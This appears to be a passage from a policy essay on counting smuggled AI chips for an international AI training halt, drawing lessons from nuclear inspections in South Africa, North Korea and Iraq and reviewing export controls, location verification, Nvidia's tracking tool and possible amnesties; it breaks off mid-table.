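If the right-hand side is too small, the plant may have made HEU that nobody declared. The inspectors found apparent discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants. Neither of the two IAEA reports gives their size. One likely cause is that the managers had put little financial value on depleted uranium and had no proper system for measuring it.

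A small error in measuring the depleted uranium can make it seem that enough U-235 for a bomb is missing. In an invented example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of U-235, and makes 400 kilograms of 90% HEU. The HEU holds 360 kilograms of U-235, and the other 351 are in the depleted uranium, at a concentration of about 0.35%. If the staff measured 0.30%, about 52 kilograms would seem to be missing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of U-235 in HEU as enough for one weapon.

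The inspectors could resolve most of this because South Africa gave them extensive records and let them visit every place they asked to see. The agreement required it to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors received the plants' accounting and operating records, including electricity data from 1980 onwards. South Africa also gave them its own yearly figures for missing material, but they set these aside as too uncertain. It refused, however, to name the suppliers of some imported uranium, and it withheld the shipping papers.

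After four more visits and many thousands of records, normal measurement error could explain the remaining discrepancy at the plant that had made the HEU. The inspectors' estimate of how much HEU the plant could have produced was also consistent with the declaration. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported these results 22 months and 22 inspection missions after the first declaration. The second plant, which made low-enriched fuel for a power station, still had an unexplained discrepancy. No one could trace the natural and depleted uranium in the experimental devices, because the bomb makers had thought of it as ordinary metal and kept no records.

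South Africa had declared its nuclear material but had mostly hidden what it was for. A halt census could succeed in the same way if China declared the chips, even if nobody ever explained how they had arrived. The missing supplier names are also encouraging, because they suggest that Beijing might complete a count without handing smugglers to American prosecutors. But the inspectors in South Africa could sample the imported uranium and check it against the plants' books, whereas the suppliers of smuggled chips may be the only people who know how many there were.

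### North Korea

In a declaration submitted on 4 May 1992, North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged reactor fuel. Within about two months, inspectors began to find evidence against this claim. Separation means dissolving used fuel and extracting the plutonium, which leaves a large volume of radioactive waste. Plutonium and waste from the same batch should have matching mixtures of isotopes, but the inspectors' samples of the two did not match.

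Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match", so the matching waste and plutonium had to be somewhere else (IAEA, 1993). The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but Blix said the analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon, according to Baker, so the missing amount could have been trivial or most of a bomb.

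The waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had produced. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The IAEA wanted samples from two places that looked like waste stores. North Korean officials presented one as a single-storey building, but satellite pictures taken during its construction showed another storey below. At the other, workers had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

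North Korea insisted that both places were military and objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection, which it had never done before for an undeclared site. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations, for reasons set out in the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

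In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer check its claim that the fuel was the original core. An agreement with the United States that October froze the reactor and related plants but left the 1992 question open. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) lists 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the declaration. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December 2002. According to a 2022 IAEA report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, inspectors had not had access to any location in the country since April 2009.

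The inspectors knew almost from the start that the declaration was wrong, but they never learned by how much. Inspectors counting AI chips for a halt could easily end up in the same position after finding a single undeclared cluster.

### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its banned weapons and let inspectors destroy them. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons. UNSCOM's fullest accounting is its *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999). Iraq admitted deciding in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep a substantial part of its weapons. It had also secretly destroyed large quantities itself, so UNSCOM had to distinguish the weapons Iraq had destroyed from any it still had.

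The nuclear inspectors made faster progress, partly because they found a large cache of documents in the autumn of 1991. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an IAEA account in which Iraqi officials took most of them back for about six hours and removed some. The rest still gave a thorough picture of the secret programme. By July 1997 the IAEA had sent 34 teams and carried out 573 inspections. These took 5,057 person-days, excluding routine monitoring, according to *Iraq's fulfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate. That is about 14 years of one person's time, so a shortage of labour does not explain the delay.

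In October 1997 the IAEA reported a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme. According to IAEA (2003), the agency saw no sign at the time that Iraq could still make significant amounts of weapon-usable material. Five matters remained open. Iraq declared them closed, but the agency replied in IAEA (1997) that Iraq had given no basis for this. A team returned that December to try to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

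UNSCOM had more difficulty. In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, a senior general, left Iraq, and the government then handed over a large collection of documents. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had misled it for four years, and it had to revise favourable conclusions it had based on what Iraq had told it. The table shows where some of the main accounts stood at the end of the 1990s.

| What UNSCOM was counting | Iraq's figure | State of the account |
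|---|---|---|
| Missiles imported from the Soviet Union | 819 | 817 accounted for by 1997 |
| Home-built missiles held by the army in 1991 | 7 | No remains found |
| R-400 aerial bombs | 1,550 made | About 500 too badly destroyed to verify |
| Mustard-gas shells "lost" after the war | 550 | None found |
| Biological weapons | No reliable figure | No balance possible |

UNSCOM was dealing with the same uncooperative government in every case, so the differences in its results probably have much to do with what it was counting. The imported missiles had come from one seller and carried serial numbers, and accounting for 817 of them took six years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. UNSCOM had no firm starting total for the biological weapons.

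Even counting missiles with serial numbers was harder than it had to be. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, found Iraqi papers that listed all 819 Scud-variant missiles by serial number and recorded what had happened to nearly every one. The group reports in *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* that the UN had apparently never seen these papers. Iraq seems to have built its declaration from interviews with more than 100 people who had seen the missiles, or claimed to have. Even with the papers, the group could not fully account for two missiles. One clue was a nozzle with an unreadable number, and debris that searchers had recorded in 1992 was missing when they checked again in 1996.

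In 1999, eight years after the war, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer questions that would let it verify what Iraq had bought abroad for its weapons programmes. In July 1998, its inspectors had found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which would mean that more were left in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document away.

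Iraq argued in August 1998 that UNSCOM should either prove that it still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM answered that Iraq had the duty to disclose and controlled the relevant information. Inspections stopped that December and resumed in November 2002 under a successor body, UNMOVIC. The Project on Defense Alternatives concludes that neither organisation could confidently state that it had accounted for everything. The invasion of March 2003 ended the inspections, and later searches found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had probably destroyed many of the unaccounted-for weapons without keeping proof.

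A halt census could produce the same false alarm. A dealer in Shenzhen who panicked and dumped 500 H100s a week before inspectors arrived would leave the same gap in the count as one who had buried them. The Chinese government might be unable to prove which had happened.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors weigh and sample material that a country has usually made in its own plants, while chip inspectors would count separate objects, most of which came from a few factories.

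| | Enriched uranium or plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighing and sampling, with measurement error | Counting whole items |
| Evidence of the total | Records of the country's own plants | Makers' records, which may name the wrong buyer |
| Identity of each unit | Isotope mixture, which can link it to a batch | Serial number |
| Sign left after removal | Waste and contaminated equipment | Almost none |
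| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 in HEU | 330 to 330,000 H100e, depending on the training limit |
| Space needed | A fist for a few kilograms of plutonium | About 40 to 40,000 eight-chip H100 servers |

Serial numbers would be the biggest advantage in counting chips. Inspectors failed to account for only 2 of the 819 imported missiles, or 0.24%. A census that did as well on the 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents estimated by Epoch AI would miss about 1,600. Those chips could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty within 100 days, but a run of 10^25 operations would need twice as many to finish in that time.

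But the 819 missiles came from a direct sale to Iraq, so everyone could agree on the starting number. Nvidia would also have serial numbers for the smuggled B200s, but its records would list them under customers in Malaysia or Thailand. Inspectors would not be able to tell which chips had gone to China unless those customers, or the servers' later owners, also had to show their chips.

A single discovery might reveal more in a chip census than it did in North Korea, where the mismatched samples proved that more plutonium existed but not how much. If inspectors found a server in Shenzhen whose serial number belonged to an order of 600, they would have good reason to ask about the other 599, and the seller's list would give them the type and serial number of each. This would work only if the label belonged to that server, which inspectors could not assume after the alleged replicas in the Supermicro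 case.

The biggest disadvantage for inspectors counting chips is the lack of physical traces. An enrichment plant stays contaminated after the uranium has gone, and North Korea could not easily move thousands of cubic metres of waste. A room that held 1,000 B200s last month looks like any other empty room with heavy cabling. Heat and power use reveal chips only while they are running.

### Would cooperation, records and access help as much?

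Cooperation would probably achieve less in China than it did in South Africa. The South African government had already given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it, so it offered more than the agreement required. A government that had sincerely joined a halt might do the same. But in all three countries the state itself had hidden what inspectors were looking for, and officials knew the answers or could find them out. Private dealers smuggled the chips into China, so Beijing may not have all the answers.

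Baker describes a rule that lets the IAEA report a state to the Security Council without proof that it has diverted material, if the agency cannot verify that the state has complied. The IAEA's board condemned North Korea on this basis although nobody had found the undeclared plutonium. If a halt used the same rule, China could declare everything it knew about and still fail because of dealers it had not found. Without the rule, China could answer every question as Iraq did in 1998, by telling the inspectors to prove their case.

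The surviving records of chip smuggling would be patchier than South Africa's enrichment records. Operators of an enrichment plant have their own reasons to log what it makes, and inspectors could still read South Africa's operating records some 15 years later. Smugglers need records to get paid, and American investigators have bank transfers and messages from the cases they have found, but dealers who haven't been caught have less reason to keep old files. Inspectors would also need answers from Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Taiwan, and UNSCOM's long wait for replies about Iraq's purchases suggests that these could come slowly.

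Customs records would help mainly with shipments made after a halt. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest watching trade data for sudden surges in chip imports, but note that a government could evade this by using older chips or making its own. Chips smuggled before the halt would be among those older chips, and would already have crossed the border.

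Inspectors would need faster access than they had in the 1990s. North Korea had months between the IAEA's first questions and its formal demand, and used some of that time to landscape a suspected waste site. A chip owner could move a small cluster in one night with a few lorries. UNSCOM had about the broadest powers any inspectors have had, yet Iraq kept moving 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. Servers would be no harder to move. A right to inspect with a week's notice would therefore be much less useful for a small cluster than for a nuclear site.

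### Baker's comparison with AI treaties

The three cases date from before nuclear inspections were strengthened, when the IAEA concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker, who went on to lead the RAND working paper on verifying AI agreements, reviewed the whole record of nuclear verification, including treaties between Washington and Moscow and bans on nuclear tests. He found that the strongest inspection system of each kind had no known major failures and had caught the few known attempts at serious cheating.

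Governments responded to Iraq's secret programme by strengthening the inspection system with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any relevant location at short notice. Many states have not adopted it. Even where it applies, the IAEA relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. The agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material from declared facilities, but it has no comparably thorough process for undeclared ones. A halt census would probably also be better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones.

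Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about treaties on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He argues that, with proper preparation, governments could reduce the main foreseeable difficulties to a size they managed in the nuclear case. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. He also argues that they should set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand later, because each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one.

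His argument is persuasive on the obstacles he mainly considers, which are secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent. Chips that went missing before any system existed are a different problem, much closer to the undeclared sites that the IAEA missed in its early years. An early register would help with that too, since every chip it recorded would be one fewer to search for at the start of a halt. "No known major failures" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a successful violation might never have been discovered.

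The treaties between Washington and Moscow resemble a halt census more closely in that two great powers declared their missiles and launchers, gave some of them unique identifiers, and let each other's inspectors count them. But the inspectors visited only declared sites, and neither country had to count missiles that its own citizens had bought on a black market. To find secret sites, the two countries relied on satellites and, presumably, spies.

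### The limits of three cases

South Africa, North Korea and Iraq are well documented because something hidden was revealed in each. If a government hid part of its stock and passed its inspections, the count would look like a success, so these cases cannot show how often counts fail. Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of cooperation from the effects of good records and open access, since South Africa had all of these together.

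The inspected countries were also much weaker than the governments behind the inspectors. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions. China and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution, and either could respond to an unwelcome inspection by closing its data centres to the other's inspectors. That might make both more careful about accusations, or less willing to follow up on suspicious findings.

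The number of items to count is also much larger. UNSCOM spent six years trying to account for 819 missiles, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025 alone. The weapons in all three countries belonged to the state, whereas many of the chips belong to companies and dealers who bought them for ordinary commercial reasons. Some of these owners might come forward if an amnesty made it safe.

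## Can the hidden chips be brought into the count?

Inspectors would not have to rely entirely on holders coming forward. To enforce the export controls, American officials have visited foreign buyers, seized smugglers' messages and bank records, logged licence applications and pressed Nvidia to track its products. A halt census could use all of this, which is the best argument that the controls help a count as well as harm it. Alexander argues similarly on Astral Codex Ten that, for new chips, a deal would only have to tighten governments' existing restrictions on whom manufacturers may supply and let both countries take part in the audits.

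The table shows where each source of information stood in early December 2026.

| Source | Status | Does it reach chips already in China? |
|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | In use by BIS and Nvidia | Rarely |
| Criminal files | Six American investigations and a case in Taiwan | Yes, if a file names the buyer |
| Licence records | About 880,000 chips approved; Nvidia has stopped shipping | Only licensed chips |
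| Nvidia's tracking tool | Covers over 100,000 GPUs | No |
| Chip Security Act | In the annual defence bill, not yet law | No |

### Checks, case files and licences

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. Most checks on AI chips take place outside China, at the declared buyer's address, so a failed check shows that the chips are gone but not where they went. That is still useful, because a server missing from Malaysia is one more to look for elsewhere. Nvidia will continue its own visits to customers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

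Criminal files are more valuable because they can identify buyers inside China, but they cover only part of the trade. Epoch AI's 12 alleged cases come to about 150,000 H100e after its discounts for doubtful claims, so even if every file led to the chips, inspectors would find less than a quarter of the median estimate of 660,000. Some buyers will have resold their chips. American prosecutors also could not simply hand over everything, because federal rules keep grand jury evidence secret and some defendants may still be awaiting trial.

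A server found in China can be traced to its original sale. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts a Bloomberg report of Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre with reported links to Alice Huang. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Inspectors could trace any server they found to its first customer in the same way, then ask what else that customer had bought. Malaysia could not easily start from the sales instead, since its trade minister is still urging Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs.

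Congress may add a source of tips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information produces. The bill would also guarantee confidentiality and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The office of its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. But because the reward depends on fines, someone who reported 2,000 H100s in a Chengdu warehouse might earn nothing if American authorities could not fine the company responsible.

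Licence records are the most accurate of these sources, but they cover none of the smuggled chips. Without the controls, Nvidia would presumably have sold many of those chips directly to Chinese companies and listed them under the right names, as it did with the H20s. For chips already in China, enforcement has recovered only some of the information inspectors lost because of the controls.

### The Chip Security Act

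The Chip Security Act would make the checks compulsory for new exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, although the White House may still ask for changes.

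The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the relevant clauses, which require the mechanism to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists Commerce's options as site inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip that reveal its location. ZDNet Korea adds that the bill does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, that existing business practices can count, and that Commerce may waive some rules.

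A company might therefore comply by continuing its existing kind of site visit. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants used replicas to prepare for this kind of visit. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, says the bill should call for random audits instead of "periodic" ones, so that owners have no time to move chips. Commerce could settle this in the detailed rules.

The act would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This could be the act's most useful provision for a census, because it would give inspectors a dated list of suspicious sales.

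If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027. It would then cover chips leaving the United States or changing hands abroad. In practice it would not cover a B200 that reached Shenzhen in 2025, even though a resale within China is technically a transfer within a foreign country. It would also not cover chips that stay in the United States, which is a serious gap for a census of both countries. Hao Global, for example, bought its chips in the United States.

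The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer requests for comment. Its announcement two weeks later suggests that Foster's account was at least partly right.

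### How location verification works

Location verification is a technical check of roughly where a chip is. The most discussed method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key alongside the chip's serial number.
2. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
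3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back immediately.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.
5. The reply time gives the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

The sum in the last step is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

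Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of reply time allows for 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip that should be in Johor and gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 at the full speed of light.

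A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a congested network. Distance sets a minimum reply time but no maximum, so this test can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. An owner could hide a chip in Johor by delaying its replies.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the accuracy as about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. The figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology by way of another news site, so it deserves some caution. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, that accuracy would require timing the signal's journey to within about a third of a millisecond. It would still be too coarse to tell central Singapore from Johor Bahru, or one data centre from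 another nearby. The method also does not show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips abroad.

The signature matters as much as the timing. If somebody extracted the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen, a computer in Johor could answer in its place. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would be far more work than sticking labels on replicas, but a government might think it worthwhile.

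The greatest limitation of a census is that a chip must be switched on and connected to respond. A server in a warehouse will not respond, nor will a cluster that its owner has disconnected from the internet, and a secret training run does not need an internet connection. A chip might also fail to respond because it has broken or its owner has scrapped it. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips did not respond on any given day for ordinary reasons, 1,000 missing chips would be hard to distinguish from chips under repair.

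### Nvidia's tracking tool

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes. The main technical change is that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (firms that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool it introduced in 2025. The tool lets these firms "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to a quote in Business Standard.

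Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Going by Epoch AI's ownership data, that is probably about half a percent of the world's AI chips. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked Nvidia's figure, and that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to firms that refuse.

Nvidia's technical description presents the tool mainly as a way to keep large fleets of GPUs running well. The owner installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data on temperature, power and faults to Nvidia's cloud service but cannot change the server's settings. It also collects signed measurements of the GPU's internal software, which the GPU produces using a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia's service compares these measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This process, called attestation, runs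 daily or on request. Attestation would help an inspector because a non-working replica could not produce a valid signature.

Attestation covers identity, but the sources differ on how the tool establishes location. The technical description mentions grouping servers by site but no timing check. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. TechSpot described an earlier release as showing the physical location of GPUs. If the location were just what the owner typed in when enrolling, the tool would add little to a signed declaration.

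Older chips cannot use attestation, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. H100s and H200s can run the agent without it, but the A100's generation is not on the list of supported chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. If few Blackwells were smuggled before then, about 70% of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, with nearly half of the computing power, could not use attestation even if their holders wanted to.

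Holders of smuggled chips in China are unlikely to install the agent voluntarily, but the tool could still help identify those chips by elimination. If Nvidia required a Malaysian neocloud to enrol every GPU it had ever bought, the ones that never appeared would be broken, in storage or gone, and inspectors would have a list of serial numbers to ask about. Whether the new requirement covers past purchases will therefore matter more to a census than the accuracy of the location check.

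Once a halt began, the same technique could solve the problem of owners moving servers from one inspected site to the next. Inspectors could query every declared chip in the country within the same hour. Each chip has its own key, so they would not count any chip twice, even if the timing was too rough to show which of two neighbouring buildings it was in. This would make the count of declared chips more reliable, but it would not find undeclared ones.

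### Registers and intelligence

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed measures that would fill some of these gaps. It supports the Chip Security Act and wants BIS to make sure that chipmakers know who their customers are, and to use that information to maintain a registry of AI chips. It argues that the registry would also support verification and intelligence work.

A registry started now would help only with new chips, and it would have to follow each one through later sales, as Scher and Thiergart's chain of custody would. IFP also assumes that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment will leave virtually all production to American chipmakers. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, that outcome is a long way off, and Huawei has no reason to report its chips to BIS.

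For chips that no registry lists, IFP proposes that American intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of computing power and how they use it. The methods would include intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and accounting for chips through the supply chain. IFP compares this with the way the agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA. It also expects that the agencies would have to do much of the verification if Washington wanted a deal before verification technology was ready. It says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on that technology.

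Intelligence and the criminal files are the only measures discussed so far that are designed to find a chip whose owner is hiding it. But intelligence has a weakness in a joint count, because an agency may know that a building in Guizhou holds 8,000 B200s without being able to explain how it knows.

### Would Beijing accept these tools?

Chinese officials have already objected to tracking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door security risks in the H20. Its notice referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and location functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. The complaint may have been partly a bargaining move, since Beijing wanted companies to buy domestic chips, but a system that reveals to an American company where Chinese data centres are, and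 perhaps lets it switch them off, would be a risk to China in any crisis.

A halt would change the terms somewhat. Inspectors would learn the addresses of declared data centres anyway, so the check would reveal little more about those. The tracking would also apply to American chips if the agreement covered them, which the Chip Security Act would not. Nvidia has published the source code of its agent, so Chinese engineers could examine what the program sends.

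The keys would be harder to agree on. Nvidia's service checks whether a Blackwell's signature is genuine, so Beijing would be trusting an American company to certify chips in China. Washington would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. The two governments could each run a copy of the checking service, or use servers in a neutral country, but nobody is known to have built such a system. IFP recommends that the two countries use the AI dialogue they began in September 2026 to discuss which verification technologies to use, and whether to audit each other or leave auditing to a third party. That dialogue would be a sensible place to discuss the keys, particularly if they did so before American law fixed a design.

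Beijing would probably find enforcement files less acceptable than the technology. To Chinese officials, an American indictment is an accusation under a law they reject. North Korea objected in 1993 when the IAEA used information from another country, and Beijing could do the same. Inspectors might avoid this objection by using the files only to choose which sites to visit. If they found servers, they would not need to rely on the indictment, and if they found none, they would not have accused anyone.

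Using the files would also have a drawback, because it would show every Chinese company that American prosecutors were sharing information with inspectors. Holders of smuggled chips would reasonably wonder whether inspectors were also sharing what they were told with prosecutors.

### What an amnesty would have to change

In the AI 2040 scenario, the two governments offer money and legal immunity to people holding chips that satellites have not found. For such an amnesty to help a census, holders would have to be safe from punishment and provide serial numbers, so that inspectors could match the chips to sales records. The chips would also have to end up somewhere inspectors could watch them.

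American law is the larger obstacle. BIS's General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, store, use or service a controlled item they know was exported illegally, so a company in Hangzhou that knowingly runs smuggled B200s may itself be breaking US rules. Criminal violations of the Export Control Reform Act carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so someone who smuggled chips in late 2025 will be at risk until late 2030.

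Much of this could change without new legislation. The president can pardon a whole class of people for past federal offences, as Jimmy Carter did in 1977 for men who had avoided the Vietnam draft. BIS could issue a general authorisation for holders to keep, move and repair registered chips, and could promise not to put them on the Entity List for coming forward. But legislation passed in the meantime might interfere. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill, is intended to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and it might conflict with a general authorisation covering B200s. The Chip Security Act's reporting duty could oblige Nvidia to pass on the information that an amnesty was meant to protect.

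Politics could be a bigger obstacle than law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for more investigations and stricter controls after the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Democrats will have majorities in both houses of Congress from January. A president who proposed to pardon chip smugglers would need to offer a halt agreement of obvious value in return.

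Chinese law would need fewer changes, since it does not punish owning or reselling banned chips. Beijing would mainly have to require registration and penalise failure to register. It would also have to forgive import offences, such as false customs declarations, unpaid import tax or bringing in restricted H20s. China's Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies, so the government would have to approve sharing serial numbers with any inspectors who might qualify as foreign law enforcement.

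Immunity for the holder alone may not be enough, because a serial number also exposes the supplier. Washington could extend immunity to suppliers, but that would mean abandoning cases like Supermicro's. A narrower promise would bar prosecutors from using the declarations but let them use evidence they found by other means. Holders might not believe it, because they could not easily tell whether a later indictment had relied on their declarations. An inspectorate could reassure them somewhat by keeping the serial numbers itself and telling Washington only how many had matched.

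### What disclosure schemes have achieved

No government has offered an amnesty for smuggled AI chips. The closest examples with measured results are tax amnesties and gun buybacks, which, like a chip amnesty, relied on people to reveal property that the authorities could not easily find.

| Scheme | What came forward | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| US offshore accounts, 2009–2018 | 56,000 taxpayers, who paid $11.1 billion | No reliable total |
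| Indonesian tax amnesty, 2016–2017 | About 4,900 trillion rupiah of assets, of which 147 trillion came from abroad into Indonesia | A target of 1,000 trillion brought home |
| New Zealand gun buyback, 2019 | About 56,000 banned guns | An estimate of 56,000 to 173,000 in circulation |

The American scheme offered Americans with secret foreign bank accounts a way to avoid criminal charges if they paid back taxes, interest and substantial penalties. Tens of thousands came forward, and fear of discovery seems to have been the main reason. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to give the US government details of about 4,450 of the roughly 52,000 accounts the government had requested. Clients of UBS and other banks could not know whether they were on a list. According to the Internal Revenue Service, disclosures peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017, partly because the agency had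 begun to offer a cheaper alternative.

Holders of smuggled chips would be in a similar position if inspectors already had Nvidia's sales lists, the criminal files and a few serial numbers from servers found in China. Governments might then need to pay them very little. But American taxpayers had to fear their own government, and Chinese holders would not unless Beijing took part in the threat.

In Indonesia's amnesty, people were willing to declare assets but not to move them. The assets brought home from abroad were only about 3% of the total declared and fell 85% short of the target. The shortfall is a better measure of people's reluctance than the 3%, because most of the declared assets were already in the country. Owners who sent B200s to a monitored data centre would similarly give up control of them. Governments could expect a better result from an amnesty that, at least at first,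 let owners register chips where they were and had inspectors come to them. However, chips left with their owners would be easier to divert, and the count would be less useful for enforcing a halt.

An amnesty for hidden chips would leave inspectors unsure what share of them had been registered. New Zealand had this problem with guns after the Christchurch mosque shootings, when it paid owners up to 95% of a banned gun's price. The police had licensed gun owners but had no register of most of the guns, and the accounting firm KPMG's estimate of the total was so wide that the buyback could have collected nearly every banned gun or only a third of them. Similarly, if chip holders registered 250,000 H100e, that would be 86% of the total at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and 16% at the top.

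Registration may work better for chips than for guns, because guns are spread among many thousands of households, while much of the smuggled computing power may belong to a few companies with large data centres. Suppose those companies hold half of the 660,000 H100e and register all of it, while other holders register only a third of theirs. The register would then include about 440,000 H100e and miss 220,000, all in smaller lots. If one of the large holders were a military programme, the register would miss much more, and no payment would change that.

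Buying 330,000 H100e of smuggled chips at their marked-up prices in China would cost about $9 billion to $12 billion, which two governments could afford. But anyone who could still buy chips lawfully in Malaysia would make a large profit by smuggling them to Shenzhen and handing them in. A lower price would remove that incentive, but owners who needed the chips for their business would then keep them. Letting owners continue to use registered chips for permitted work, as Scher and colleagues propose, costs less and does not reward new smuggling.

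### Three policies before a halt

Governments could try to reduce the hidden stock before inspectors begin counting. Washington could enforce the controls more strictly, or license sales to China on condition that buyers report where the chips are. Or both governments could wait and offer an amnesty when they sign an agreement.

The table compares the policies for a halt that begins at the start of 2029, the year of the deal in AI 2040. It uses Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025, assumes that 480,000 more arrived in 2026, and ignores chips that have failed. Nobody has measured the effect of any of these policies, and the table's value for each is an assumption chosen to show its size.

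| Policy | Smuggled chips not in the count, H100e | Cost to the controls' aims |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.1 million | None |
| Enforcement halves smuggling from 2027 | 1.6 million | None |
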